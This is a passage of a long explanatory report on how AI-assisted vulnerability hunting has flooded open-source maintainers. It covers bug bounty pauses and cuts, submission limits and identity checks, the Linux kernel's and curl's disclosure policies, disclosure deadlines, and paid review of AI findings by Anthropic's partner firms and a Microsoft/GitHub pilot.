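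The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for curl's bounty, closed to new submissions soon afterwards. Software companies finance the fund and HackerOne runs it, and it had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne's explanation that AI was speeding up discovery and that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had changed, so its complaint was partly about real flaws. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) reported the pause in mid-April.

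This pause also ended rewards at projects that had not chosen to stop them. Node.js had offered bounties through the fund since 2016 and has no budget of its own for them. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the project still accepts and triages reports and would consider paying again if it found a sponsor. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its own bounty in April because of low-quality reports. It hoped to restart once it had better filters, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

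In October, Google went further than curl and stopped accepting, as well as paying for, reports of product vulnerabilities (flaws in the software itself) under its open-source bounty. The bounty, launched in 2022, covers software that Google releases, such as the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. According to Markovic, Google still honours reports from before 1 October and may accept some others through its separate bounty for cloud products. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

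In the meantime, Google has pointed researchers to its other bounties and to a programme that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Senders must do more to get paid for an improvement, since a patch takes more work than a claim. A patch also gives the maintainers something closer to a finished repair, although they still have to review it.

GitHub runs a bounty for flaws in its own products, and on 27 July it cut the public rewards by at least half at every severity level. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that a critical flaw had previously earned $20,000 to more than $30,000. GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) gives the new rates:

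| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher can qualify for the higher rates with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. This gives researchers who have already done good work a reason to spend time on the next report, which reduces the main drawback of a lower bounty. But a report that costs one dollar to produce would still be profitable with a 5% chance of earning even the $250 reward. GitHub therefore also limited submissions from people without a good record.

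### Asking for more evidence

A programme can also refuse to read a report until the sender has done more of the work. GitHub's *Raising the bar* allows bounty hunters to use AI but requires them to reproduce the flaw and show what an attacker could achieve. It applies the same standard to the output of older scanners. Reports should consist of a short summary, steps to reproduce the flaw with evidence, and a statement of its impact.

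Node.js requires that maintainers be able to reproduce a flaw with standard open-source tools or confirm it from the source code. Otherwise they close the report as "not applicable", which lowers the sender's reputation on HackerOne. Stenberg asks curl's reporters for a reproducer too, along with the human-written opening paragraph. An informed reporter can write that paragraph in a couple of minutes, but curl's maintainers can't easily tell whether a language model wrote it.

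Producing a reproducer also takes less extra effort than it used to, because agents now build them routinely. Requiring one still stops people who have only a chatbot's answer, but it does much less to stop someone with a good harness from sending twenty accurate reports about combinations of options that nobody uses.

A banned sender can open another account, so penalties work only if they reach the person who sent the report. Bugcrowd's queue grew by 334% in three weeks in March 2026, and the company found that some senders were using several accounts at once. It introduced permanent bans for these "submission farming" operations. An account with ten invalid reports in a row may be suspended for 30 days if the sender used AI or automation without checking the results.

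In May, Bugcrowd began requiring everyone to verify their identity before submitting to the paid programmes it manages. HackerOne has a similar requirement, according to its *Restricted from Submissions*. Neither company requires verification for programmes that accept reports without paying for them. This keeps an easy way in for beginners, but a volunteer project that ends its bounty to discourage slop may also lose the identity check.

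Readers of Stenberg's July 2025 post suggested charging reporters a small amount and letting trusted researchers vouch for people without a reputation. A deposit looks effective in the table above, but $30 is a lot of money in some countries, and many teenagers can't pay online. The project would also profit from every rejection, giving reporters a reason to distrust its decisions. The big platforms have relied on limits and identity checks instead.

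### Limiting each sender

A limit on submissions stops a sender from multiplying their profit by sending more reports, though the profit on each report stays the same. HackerOne bases its limits on a score called Signal, the average reputation a user has earned per report over the past 365 days. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* lets each programme choose a minimum score between −1.0 and 7.0, or none. The usual setting is 0.0, which excludes people whose recent record is negative overall. Only a minority of active researchers score above 3.0.

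People below the minimum get three trial reports to use across all the programmes whose requirements they don't meet. If a programme accepts one for further work, the allowance returns to three. If all three fail, they have to wait up to 90 days for more. A sender whose reports keep failing can therefore submit only about a dozen a year, so the hundred reports in the earlier example would take about eight years.

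Node.js introduced a minimum HackerOne Signal score of 1.0 after it received more than 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January. NodeSource's *Understanding Node.js’ New Signal Requirement for Security Reports* puts the usual number at six or seven a month. The project at first let newcomers submit a few reports. According to a 19 February update to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), new researchers without a score can no longer report through HackerOne and have to contact the security team through a chat service.

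Bugcrowd instead limits how many reports a researcher can have open at once. Under its *Submission Limits for MBB Programs*, the limit is five, and accounts with a good record are exempt. This ties the flow of reports to the reviewers' speed, since a researcher at the limit has to wait for a decision before submitting more. But accepted reports also count until they are closed, so a newcomer who finds six real flaws may have to hold one back.

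Apple also capped open reports to its bug bounty program in August (Washenko, *Apple caps bug bounty program due to deluge of AI submissions*, 2026). *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) describes concern that the cap could delay credible reports.

There is little evidence on how well such limits work. In an older post, *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements*, HackerOne found that 28% of all reports were spam or not applicable, and that 10% of its users had sent half of those. In the best case, where a threshold blocked exactly these users and they had sent nothing useful, the share of invalid reports would have fallen to about 16%. Senders who spread their reports over many accounts would be harder to block. Bugcrowd announced the size of its March surge but not how far the new rules reduced it.

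Reputation also does not protect against good researchers who have become careless. Ross McKerchar, head of security at Sophos, described experienced researchers "sometimes getting led on by the agents", according to Computing. He was more worried about skilled AI developers who had built fully automated systems to scan for vulnerabilities and submit reports.

### curl's move to GitHub and back

When curl ended its bounty, the team also moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub, assuming that a system so many other projects used would be good enough. Within two weeks the team was planning to move them again, and on 1 March 2026 it returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports. Stenberg explained the reversal in *curl security moves again* (2026).

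Some of the problems concerned secrecy. GitHub emailed the full text of each report, and curl could not turn this off, although email may pass through insecure systems. The security team could not write comments hidden from the reporter, so it could not privately discuss whether someone was abusing the system. curl's automatic tests did not run on GitHub's private copies of the code, but this mattered less because the team already worked without such tests.

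Other missing features made it harder to deal with slop. Curl usually publishes rejected reports and marks them as invalid, but GitHub offered no way to do this. It also had no labels for counting AI slop and no direct way to block a user from within a report. Stenberg also wanted optional entry requirements, such as a minimum account age or a limit on submissions. Email would have had many of the same disadvantages, and few of GitHub's competitors had a private reporting system.

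GitHub has since promised improvements, and told maintainers in a discussion that it was looking at structured forms, rate limits and checks that would run before a report reaches a project. Several maintainers replied that they most wanted to run automatic tests on private fixes. GitHub was working on this but would not give a date, because a badly designed test system could reveal a flaw before it is fixed.

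### A month without reports

In June, curl's overloaded team decided to accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until the morning of 3 August, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. Ordinary bug reports and code changes could continue, and customers with paid support contracts would still get full service. The team also postponed its next release by two weeks, to 2 September, to leave time for any reports that had piled up.

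Somebody told the team that the CVE Program's rules require a CNA such as curl to respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg answered that in an emergency the organisation above curl in the programme could assign an identifier itself. No such emergency arose. One person sent a report to Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it.

The maintainers felt relieved within days. They reviewed waiting changes, improved the documentation and travelled. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called the closure possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He had thought some worried companies might buy support contracts so they could still reach the team, but none did. He concluded that commercial users were not worried, though some may not have known about the closure.

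The first new report arrived 30 minutes after curl reopened. The team had feared a rush, but only seven reports came in the first week, and one was a confirmed vulnerability of low severity, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. At late May's rate of more than one a day, curl would have received more than thirty reports during the closure. If most of those reports had been held until August, the first week should have been much busier. Some people may have lost interest or moved to other projects, and others may have sent their reports later. Other security teams Stenberg belonged to stayed open in July and saw no real slowdown.

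The relief did not last into the autumn. According to Stenberg (2026), the September release fixed nine vulnerabilities in curl and its library, and the October release, six weeks later, was due to fix 22. A closure gives maintainers rest, but it does not change the flaws or the tools, and people can keep scanning the public code in the meantime.

Closing also creates a risk that someone will find a severe flaw and have nobody to tell. curl published three high-severity flaws between the start of 2021 and October 2026, about one every 23 months, which implies a roughly 4% chance of one being reported in any given month. That estimate rests on only three cases, and AI tools may have raised the chance since. Stenberg wrote in August that nobody yet knew whether attackers had gained anything from the closure, but that he would be surprised if they had.

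### Does money explain the flood?

Reports to curl decreased in the first weeks after its bounty ended, which seemed to support the idea that money had attracted the slop. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* noted the decrease on 12 February, although some AI slop had already reached the new GitHub inbox. By the end of the month he wrote that the flood had "dried out substantially". But curl had changed its platform on the day the bounty ended, and some senders may not have found the new address.

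The return to HackerOne in March makes that explanation less likely for the slop, because fabricated reports remained rare after submissions resumed there. Better AI tools may partly explain why they stayed rare.

The total number of reports is much harder to explain with money. By late May, curl was receiving twice as many as in 2025, when it still paid bounties, so at least some senders must have a motive other than money.

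Public credit is one possible motive. curl names the people who find its vulnerabilities, and a CVE record can help someone looking for work in security. The reporter who disputed curl's "lower than LOW" rating appealed to MITRE ten days after the bounty ended. Money can't be ruled out entirely, because the original report was filed while curl still paid bounties. Stenberg declined to speculate about the motive.

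Finding vulnerabilities in software as well known as curl is good publicity for companies that make AI analysers, such as AISLE. One confirmed flaw may be worth far more to such a company than curl's bounty ever paid.

Bugcrowd traced some of its worst accounts to security organisations that seemed to be training AI systems. They sent many reports with little detail and used the reviewers' verdicts to train their models to recognise valid findings. Rejections are also useful for this training, so even a report with no chance of acceptance can be worth sending. Identity checks and submission limits discourage this practice, but ending a bounty does not.

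The original formula can account for all of this if *R* includes anything a sender values. Better tools raised the chance of acceptance and lowered the cost, so even a small amount of credit may now justify a report. If a sender valued credit at $20, a report that cost $1 to produce and had a 15% chance of acceptance would still be worth sending. But an unseen reward can explain almost any behaviour, which makes the account hard to disprove. Its narrower prediction, that ending payment mainly removes people who send poor reports for money, fits what happened at curl but has not been cleanly tested.

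Node.js comes closer to one, because it lost its bounty when an outside fund closed and stayed on HackerOne throughout. But the stricter entry rules of January and February came shortly before the money ended, so anyone comparing the number of reports before and after would have to separate the two effects.

### Honest newcomers and serious flaws

Entry rules are meant to exclude careless people, but they judge everyone by past results. A rule based on three trial reports distinguishes well between a sender whose reports each have a 5% chance of success and a researcher whose reports each have a 60% chance. The sender will fail all three times in 86% of cases, and the researcher in only 6%.

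Many honest beginners fall between them. At curl's overall confirmation rate of 15%, someone would have a 61% chance of failing three times in a row and having to wait. HackerOne helps a little by returning a trial report when the failed one duplicates an accepted report that was still private. Programmes may also accept some reports that turn out not to be vulnerabilities, which would make the true chance lower than 61%. Still, a researcher may make several honest mistakes before finding a real vulnerability, and a strict threshold can stop them before they find it.

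curl would have particular trouble with a strict threshold, because most of its reports come from people it has never heard of. Some have a record with other projects, but a newcomer to HackerOne has none. The detour that Node.js offers through a chat service keeps a way open, at the cost of an extra step that a discouraged finder may not take.

A finder who cannot report a flaw privately to the maintainers may publish it, sell it or forget about it, all of which are worse for users. But an open inbox full of poor reports delays real ones, and Bugcrowd gives slower validation of legitimate findings as a reason for its limits. The balance between these dangers depends on how many serious flaws are reported by people without a track record, which is impossible to measure in a programme that turns those people away.

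## Duplicate discoveries, secrecy and disclosure deadlines

Even with rules about who may submit reports, several careful people can report the same flaw. In the spring of 2026 this happened so often on the Linux kernel's private security list that the developers stopped treating AI-found flaws as secret. They argued that if several researchers find a flaw within days of one another, attackers can find it too, and secrecy mainly delays the fix. The curl project ended secrecy for some flaws but still keeps its most serious ones private.

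### Why different people find the same flaw

People who scan an open-source project all start with the same code, and many use the same few models with similar instructions. The models have learned from much the same public advisories. Many people also look for variants of the project's published vulnerabilities, so they concentrate on the same parts of the code. A model's results vary from run to run, but a mistake it detects easily in one run is likely to turn up in others.

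Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* explains that people who report bugs to the Linux kernel's private list cannot see what others have sent, so each may believe they are the first. The maintainers have to answer every copy. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, complained about this on 17 May when he announced a test version of the kernel. He called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" and wrote that people spent all their time forwarding reports or explaining that someone had fixed the bug a week or a month earlier (quoted in GamingOnLinux, 2026).

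Some large finders publish a little information early, but not enough for anyone else to recognise a duplicate. Under the trial that Willis announced, Google names the affected product and the date of the report. Google's AI bug-finding project, Big Sleep, also joined the trial. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a code computed from the full details. The company can later use the hash to prove what it knew, but other researchers cannot use it to check for duplicates, because any difference in wording produces a different hash.

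### What maintainers have seen

Clemens Lang of Red Hat wrote on 29 April 2026 that several independent groups using language models had reported the same issue while it was still under embargo. Kroah-Hartman (2026) replied the next day, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, that duplicate reports of kernel issues were arriving within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

In *Documentation*, a discussion of the kernel's reporting rules, Tarreau (2026) mentioned on 6 May up to three reports of one issue within two days. Two days later, Tarreau estimated that there had been about one duplicate a day over the previous week. If the list was still receiving five to ten reports a day, between 10% and 20% of them were duplicates. These figures are maintainers' impressions of a few busy weeks, not published counts.

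Tarreau also asked a model running on his own equipment to look for one class of bug in all of the kernel's networking code, and it found a recently published flaw without any hint about where to look. The search did not require an expensive commercial model, though one success does not establish how often this would work.

ROI AI, a company that had reported a dozen issues to the cloud software project OpenStack, said in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that nobody there had called any of them a duplicate. The company thought people were exaggerating the problem. But if 10% to 20% of reports were duplicates, someone who sent twelve would still have a 7% to 28% chance of sending no duplicates, so this is weak evidence against the kernel developers' account. OpenStack may also attract fewer searchers than the kernel.

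### Measured overlap between tools

Controlled tests confirm that models tend to find the same flaws. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran 24 configurations of a scanner twice each and found 265 confirmed security flaws. At least two models found 227 of these, and only one model found each of the other 38 (14%). Two runs of the same model overlapped only partly. Depending on the model, between 35% and 83% of the flaws that either run found appeared in both.

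The more often one model finds a bug, the more likely another model is to find it. *PROBE* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times on a set of known bugs. Another model had a 5% chance of finding a bug that Luna missed every time, and an 87% chance of finding one that Luna found in all nine runs. If the models' successes had been unrelated within each type of bug, the chance would have been 12% to 17% however often Luna found the bug.

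Models also miss the same vulnerabilities. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) reports that three leading agents together found about nine in ten of the planted or historical targets in its test, and that all eight agents together found only one more target than the best four. All eight missed 23 targets, far more than would be expected if their errors were independent.

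Mistaken or minor findings may repeat less often. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), 85% of the known flaws a model found appeared in all five identical scans, compared with 14% of its other findings. Two matching reports are some evidence that a flaw is real. ROI AI suggested using duplicates to set priorities. But the known flaws in this test came from Snyk's own scanner, and some of the other findings may have been real.

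The overlap is smaller on difficult code. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's AI had already found in curl and seven other projects. Each model had four attempts and a generated summary of the code. Of the 95 vulnerabilities, 21 were found by every model and 11 by none. Eighteen of the 21 were in JavaScript or PHP code, while nine of the 11 were in C, the language of curl and most of the Linux kernel. The researchers, who work for AISLE, told the models which files to examine, so the models would probably have found fewer in an ordinary search.

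Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, gave seven models the harder task of searching Windows components without source code or hints. The researchers counted 110 cases in which a model found a previously unknown flaw. In 77 of them, another model had inspected the same function by the same point in its own search but never reported a flaw there.

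### How likely is a second discovery?

Suppose 50 people search a project during an embargo, each with an independent 2% chance of finding a particular flaw, and one of them finds and reports it. The chance that the other 49 all miss it is 0.98<sup>49</sup>, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one of them also finds it is about 63%.

Independence means that one person finding a flaw does not change anyone else's chance of finding it. This assumption fails when people share tools, because a flaw that one person has found is probably one that the tools find easily. The table keeps the average chance at 2% but divides the flaws into easy and hard ones.

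| Each searcher's chance of finding a flaw | Chance that someone else finds a reported flaw | Average number of other finders | Chance of a second finder if the reported flaw is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every flaw | 63% | 1.0 | — |
| 11% for one flaw in ten, 1% for the rest | 72% | 3.2 | 39% |
| 19.1% for one flaw in ten, 0.1% for the rest | 96% | 8.9 | 5% |

In the last row, maintainers would receive almost nine duplicates for a typical reported flaw, but a person who found one of the hard flaws would have only a 5% chance that someone else would find it too. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why duplicates are weak evidence against embargoes, even though maintainers might reasonably conclude from them that secrecy is useless. Most of the duplicates that maintainers see come from easy flaws, so they are a poor guide to how soon an attacker would find a hard one.

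### The case against secrecy

Torvalds proposed on 6 May that any security bug found by AI should count as public. He argued that a bug found with more or less standard AI tools is not secret, and that keeping it private only makes it harder to deal with. Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* also quotes him advising people to read the documentation and write a patch if they want to add something useful.

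Tarreau had reached a similar view earlier. In a message of 29 April in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Tarreau (2026) wrote that "embargoes now play against security", because users stay exposed while maintainers wait. He said he had begun to merge and release fixes promptly, leaving unneeded details out of the public description. But in an exchange with Kroah-Hartman, Yves-Alexis Perez pointed out that people who package the software for distributions can then miss a security fix because nobody has told them it is one.

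Keeping reports secret also takes work, and maintainers make more mistakes when they have too many reports to handle. Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for OpenStack, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that the project was accidentally breaking more embargoes as it tried to handle the large number of reports in private. Some developers were also giving secret reports to public AI services to save time. If the reports were public from the start, more of the community could help.

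Other maintainers seem to agree. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists among them the developers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, three programs that look up internet addresses. Jonathan Corbet, who edits LWN, applied the same argument to Akrites, a new Linux Foundation effort to coordinate fixes confidentially, and suspected that treating AI-found flaws as secret might slow the fixes and make things worse.

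### The kernel's rule

In the Linux kernel documentation, *Security bugs* states that anyone who used AI to identify a bug "must treat it as public" because such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Reporters should send these bugs to the relevant maintainers and a public mailing list, but should not publish the reproducer. They should only mention that they have one, so that maintainers can ask for it privately. Tarreau drafted the rule on 8 May, and Torvalds drew attention to it in his announcement nine days later.

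The earlier Linux kernel documentation allowed public reports of flaws that anyone could find again with a widely available scanning tool. The new version adds AI tools to this exception and requires such flaws to be handled publicly.

Tarreau had wanted to allow some private reports. He thought Torvalds's claim was "only 99.9% true", because skill and luck affect what a person finds with AI, and a researcher may sometimes guide a model to a flaw that nobody else would find. But he noted that most reporters wrongly believed they had done something exceptional. The final wording acknowledges that a reporter may have good reasons to think a bug is still secret, but still requires it to be handled publicly.

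The documentation is less clear about severe flaws than the rule suggests. It reserves the private list for urgent, easily exploited bugs that threaten many users, and it advises reporters to write privately if they are unsure whether a bug qualifies. A researcher who finds such a bug with AI could follow either the rule or the guidance on private reporting.

The kernel's embargoes were already short. Its developers release fixes for publicly known bugs immediately. For a private bug, they may hold back a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. This period starts when the fix is ready, unlike a 90-day deadline, which starts when the bug is reported.

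### Why severe flaws may still need a head start

Joshua Peisach objected to the kernel's rule because publishing a flaw alerts many people who would never have looked for it. Tarreau answered that withholding reproducers would slow unskilled attackers, and that criminals were probably using such flaws already. He gave no evidence for his claim about criminals, and a detailed public report may help a moderately skilled attacker even without a reproducer.

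Attackers also differ in their tools and skill. In Kim and colleagues' test, the three models with downloadable weights found 13 to 19 flaws each, while the closed flagship models found 25 to 116. In a reply to Corbet, another developer argued that once people have found the easy flaws, even a leading model needs guidance from someone who knows the project. An embargo can protect users from attackers who have neither the best models nor that knowledge.

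Cost offers less protection, because a well-funded attacker could afford the searches. Stanley relayed a colleague's argument that it is misleading to call a flaw trivial to find just because a model can find it, since AI services are slow and expensive. But the searches in Kim and colleagues' study cost a total of $53,500 in model fees, and the researchers estimated that the flaws would have earned $661,000 in bounties. Simecek and colleagues found 70 of their 95 flaws for $66, although they had told the models which files to search. A public report that names the file gives an attacker the same advantage.

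Kroah-Hartman gave a different reason for assuming that AI-found flaws are public. He said companies use a model's output to train later versions, or at least monitor that output. Stanley's colleagues had already objected to this kind of argument because some business contracts forbid the provider to train on customers' data, and because new data takes about six months to appear in a model, longer than OpenStack's 90-day limit on embargoes. The evidence from duplicates does not depend on such leaks, because two people can find the same mistake independently.

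Publishing reports can also discourage people from sending them. ROI AI wrote that it would not have reported a serious flaw to OpenStack had it known OpenStack would make the report public. When a finder stays silent, users are worse off than they would be with either an embargo or a public fix.

### curl sorts reports by severity

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws openly on GitHub, while it keeps high and critical ones private on HackerOne. A reporter who is unsure of the severity can start on HackerOne. If the flaw turns out to be low or medium severity, the team closes the report and asks the reporter to resubmit it on GitHub. Of the 22 vulnerabilities that curl fixed in its October release, 21 would have been public under this policy.

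*Scrutinize our assessments* describes a process in which a maintainer labels each report that might describe a vulnerability as awaiting assessment, and anyone may comment. The team then changes the label to low, medium or none, but will reconsider if someone makes a convincing objection. The team merges the fix as soon as it works, but waits to publish the advisory and the full CVE record until the release that contains the fix, which may be several weeks later.

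Stenberg hopes that handling reports in public will spread the work among more people, though he does not expect each report to take less work. If researchers used AI to look for gaps in the fixes before a release instead of after it, the team could close them in time. Distributions could also prepare their updates earlier. Anyone reporting a flaw can now check whether someone else has already reported it.

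Attackers can read everything too, and Stenberg accepts that they get "a slightly longer window" to exploit a flaw. curl had already been putting fixes for less serious flaws in its public code without mentioning security. Under the new policy, a flaw is public before it is fixed, and it is labelled as a vulnerability. With releases normally eight weeks apart, an attacker could have two months to exploit it, or longer if the fix misses a release.

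Someone might also publish a severe flaw by mistake. Stenberg considers this unlikely because researchers rarely understate the severity of what they report. In the first reports, senders often did not mention security in the title, so a maintainer could overlook a vulnerability among ordinary bugs. Stenberg asked readers to speak up if that happened. He has not given figures on how much outsiders have helped or whether duplicates have decreased.

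curl and the kernel would treat the same report differently. Luna Tong found the HTTP/2 flaw in curl with an AI scanner, and under a literal reading of the kernel's rule the report would have been public on 15 September, 29 days before curl released the fix. Under curl's policy it would stay private. Severity is easier to judge than whether someone used AI, which almost every sender to curl now does. But severity does not determine how hard a flaw is to find, so curl may still keep a severe flaw secret after several attackers have found it.

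### Deadlines for private reports

Finders who report flaws privately must decide how long to wait before publishing them. Google still allows 90 days, while Anthropic will set much shorter limits for flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027. The table compares Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* with Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

| | Google Project Zero | Anthropic from 2027 |
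|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 90 days | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 days for the rest |
| Extension if a fix is on the way | 14 days | 14 days |
| Deadline if attackers already use the flaw | 7 days, plus up to 3 | 7 days, plus up to 7 |
| Usual wait after a patch before full details | 30 days | 30 days |

Anthropic's 2026 policy allows 90 days for a fix, then a 45-day wait after a patch. VulnCheck, a security company, called the policy contradictory because it also promised to share details as soon as a patch was out. The new version has a similar pair of rules. Anthropic may mean that it will share some details at once and the full technical analysis later, but it does not define the difference.

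The new policy gives Anthropic considerable discretion. If Anthropic disagrees with a maintainer about severity, it will generally accept the maintainer's rating, which could extend the deadline from 30 to 45 days. It may also change a deadline if a fix is unusually complicated. If a maintainer does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator and will publish the vulnerability when the deadline expires.

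Shorter deadlines leave less time for someone else to find a flaw, if maintainers meet them. Suppose the 2% chance in the earlier example applies to a 90-day embargo and the risk is the same every day. If the fix is ready after 45 days, the chance of a second discovery falls from 63% to 39%, and if it is ready after 30 days, to 28%. But if the deadline passes without a fix, publication reveals the flaw to every attacker at once.

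Many projects would struggle to meet a 30-day disclosure deadline. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, reports that Google's Chrome browser team took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders in 2026. More than half of those fixes would have missed a 30-day deadline, even though Google has far more staff than a volunteer project. For reports that credited an AI system, the median was 16 to 26 days. Those reports may have been clearer or more urgent, so the difference does not show that AI-found flaws are generally quicker to fix.

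Maintainers appear to be far behind, according to Anthropic's own figures. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them (71%) and patched 629 (12%). Some reports were too recent for a fix, and some described flaws that the maintainers did not intend to repair, so the 12% does not measure how many flaws would be fixed by a deadline. Still, if responses do not speed up, Anthropic will often have to choose between extending its deadlines and publishing unfixed flaws.

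### Can maintainers keep pace with short deadlines?

Anthropic also promises to try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them a large number of findings, except for flaws that attackers are already using. This rule can make a short deadline workable, but only if Anthropic holds back the remaining reports.

A project that can fix two vulnerabilities a week can receive 25 reports at once and fix them all within a 90-day deadline, but only eight within a 30-day deadline. The project can fix two a week under either deadline, but the shorter one requires the sender to submit reports in smaller batches.

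A sender that paces its own reports does not limit the total a project receives. If three companies each send this project two reports a week, it receives six and can fix two, so its backlog grows by four a week. To prevent this, the senders would have to coordinate, or the project would have to set a single limit for all of them.

Holding reports back also leaves flaws unrepaired before the deadline starts. Anthropic says that it and its partner firms have confirmed many bugs that they have not yet had the capacity to report. Other people can find those bugs in the meantime. A flaw that waits four months in a sender's queue and then gets a 30-day deadline may remain open longer than one reported immediately with a 90-day deadline.

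## Paid reviewers and shared clearinghouses

Companies that scan the same project need to coordinate their reports. Several of these companies and the US government have set up bodies that collect agents' findings, check them and pass only some on to maintainers. CERT/CC has long done similar work for finders who cannot reach a software maker, but the new bodies expect thousands of findings from AI models.

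A shared clearinghouse can reject false findings, merge duplicates and write patches. Of 100 findings about one project, 20 might be false and another 30 might be duplicates. If three maintainers would each spend half an hour on every report, the low end of Stenberg's estimate for curl, removing those 50 would save them 75 hours in total. They would still have to judge the other 50 and fix the bugs they describe. The findings would also reach them later, because the clearinghouse would have to review them first, and someone has to pay its staff.

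### Anthropic's outside reviewers

Anthropic pays six security firms to check its models' findings. The firms also write the maintainer a report on each bug they confirm. The table gives Anthropic's published totals for the period up to 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by the firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
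| Reported to maintainers directly by Anthropic | 3,225 |
| Reported in all | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

By November, the firms had reviewed about a sixth of the candidates. In late May, they had reviewed 1,900 of more than 23,000, according to Slashdot's *Mythos Detected 23,000 Vulnerabilities Across 1,000 OSS Projects*. After that, the models added roughly 90 candidates a day, while the firms reviewed fewer than 30. At that pace, the firms would need about three years to review the rest, even if the models found nothing new. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step".

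A real flaw can wait for a firm to review it, then wait again for Anthropic to report it to the maintainers. The firms had judged 6,009 findings valid, the source of the 94.2% true-positive rate, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by this route. Some of the rest may have been duplicates, and others are still in Anthropic's queue of confirmed but unreported bugs. In deciding when to contact maintainers, Anthropic considers how severe the findings are and how many reports the maintainers already have.

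### Twenty-one reports and three patches a day

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings and knew of 97 patches. Over the next 164 days, it reported another 3,491 and learned of 532 more patches, or about 21 reports and three patches a day. The share of reports with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known patch tripled to 4,458.

Part of the gap exists because maintainers need time to fix even a well-reported flaw. But by November, maintainers had had the first 1,596 findings for more than five months. Even if all 629 known patches fixed flaws from that group, they would cover only about two-fifths of it.

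Anthropic's count also misses some fixes. It includes only patches Anthropic knows about, even if the maintainer never answered the report, and some maintainers release a fix without publishing an advisory. The findings had received 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, but these totals don't show how many were fixed, because one finding can have both and a maintainer can obtain an identifier before a patch is ready.

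Anthropic's totals do not show how much of the gap comes from overworked maintainers, because they do not include a count of false and "won't fix" reports. The 71% acknowledgement rate does not help much either, since an acknowledgement only means that the maintainer responded.

### Reports sent without outside review

Anthropic sent 63% of its reports directly to maintainers, without having the firms check them first, and warns that these may contain false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. The shortage of reviewers probably explains many of the other direct reports, since delaying a report of a severe flaw for months can be riskier than sending an imperfect one.

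When reports go directly to maintainers, the maintainers have to check them themselves. For example, curl's team had to reject 40 of the 45 reports in its OSS Scanner batch. Outside reviewers might have removed only some of those 40, because they do not apply curl's standard for a vulnerability.

### The MDASH pilot

GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, tried a slower process on six projects. GitHub described the pilot on 17 November in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026). All six projects had received support from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund. They included Express (a framework for building websites), ImageMagick (image-processing software) and Netty (a networking library).

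The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes a trial by Microsoft and GitHub. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code, and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab then checked the remaining findings by hand and worked out a fix for each real problem. The maintainers received a private report only after these steps.

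This process reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 reports, according to GitHub's *The best things in open source are built together*. By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the flaws and included 14 of the fixes in official releases. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than 5% of the raw findings reached a maintainer. Anthropic's firms judge a much higher share of findings valid, but the two figures are consistent because GitHub's raw findings include duplicates and findings that no human had checked.

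The manual checks took about two days per project. That is about an hour per report if one person did the work, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers worked both days. At that pace, a similar team would need more than five years to cover the 680 projects that have received reports from Anthropic.

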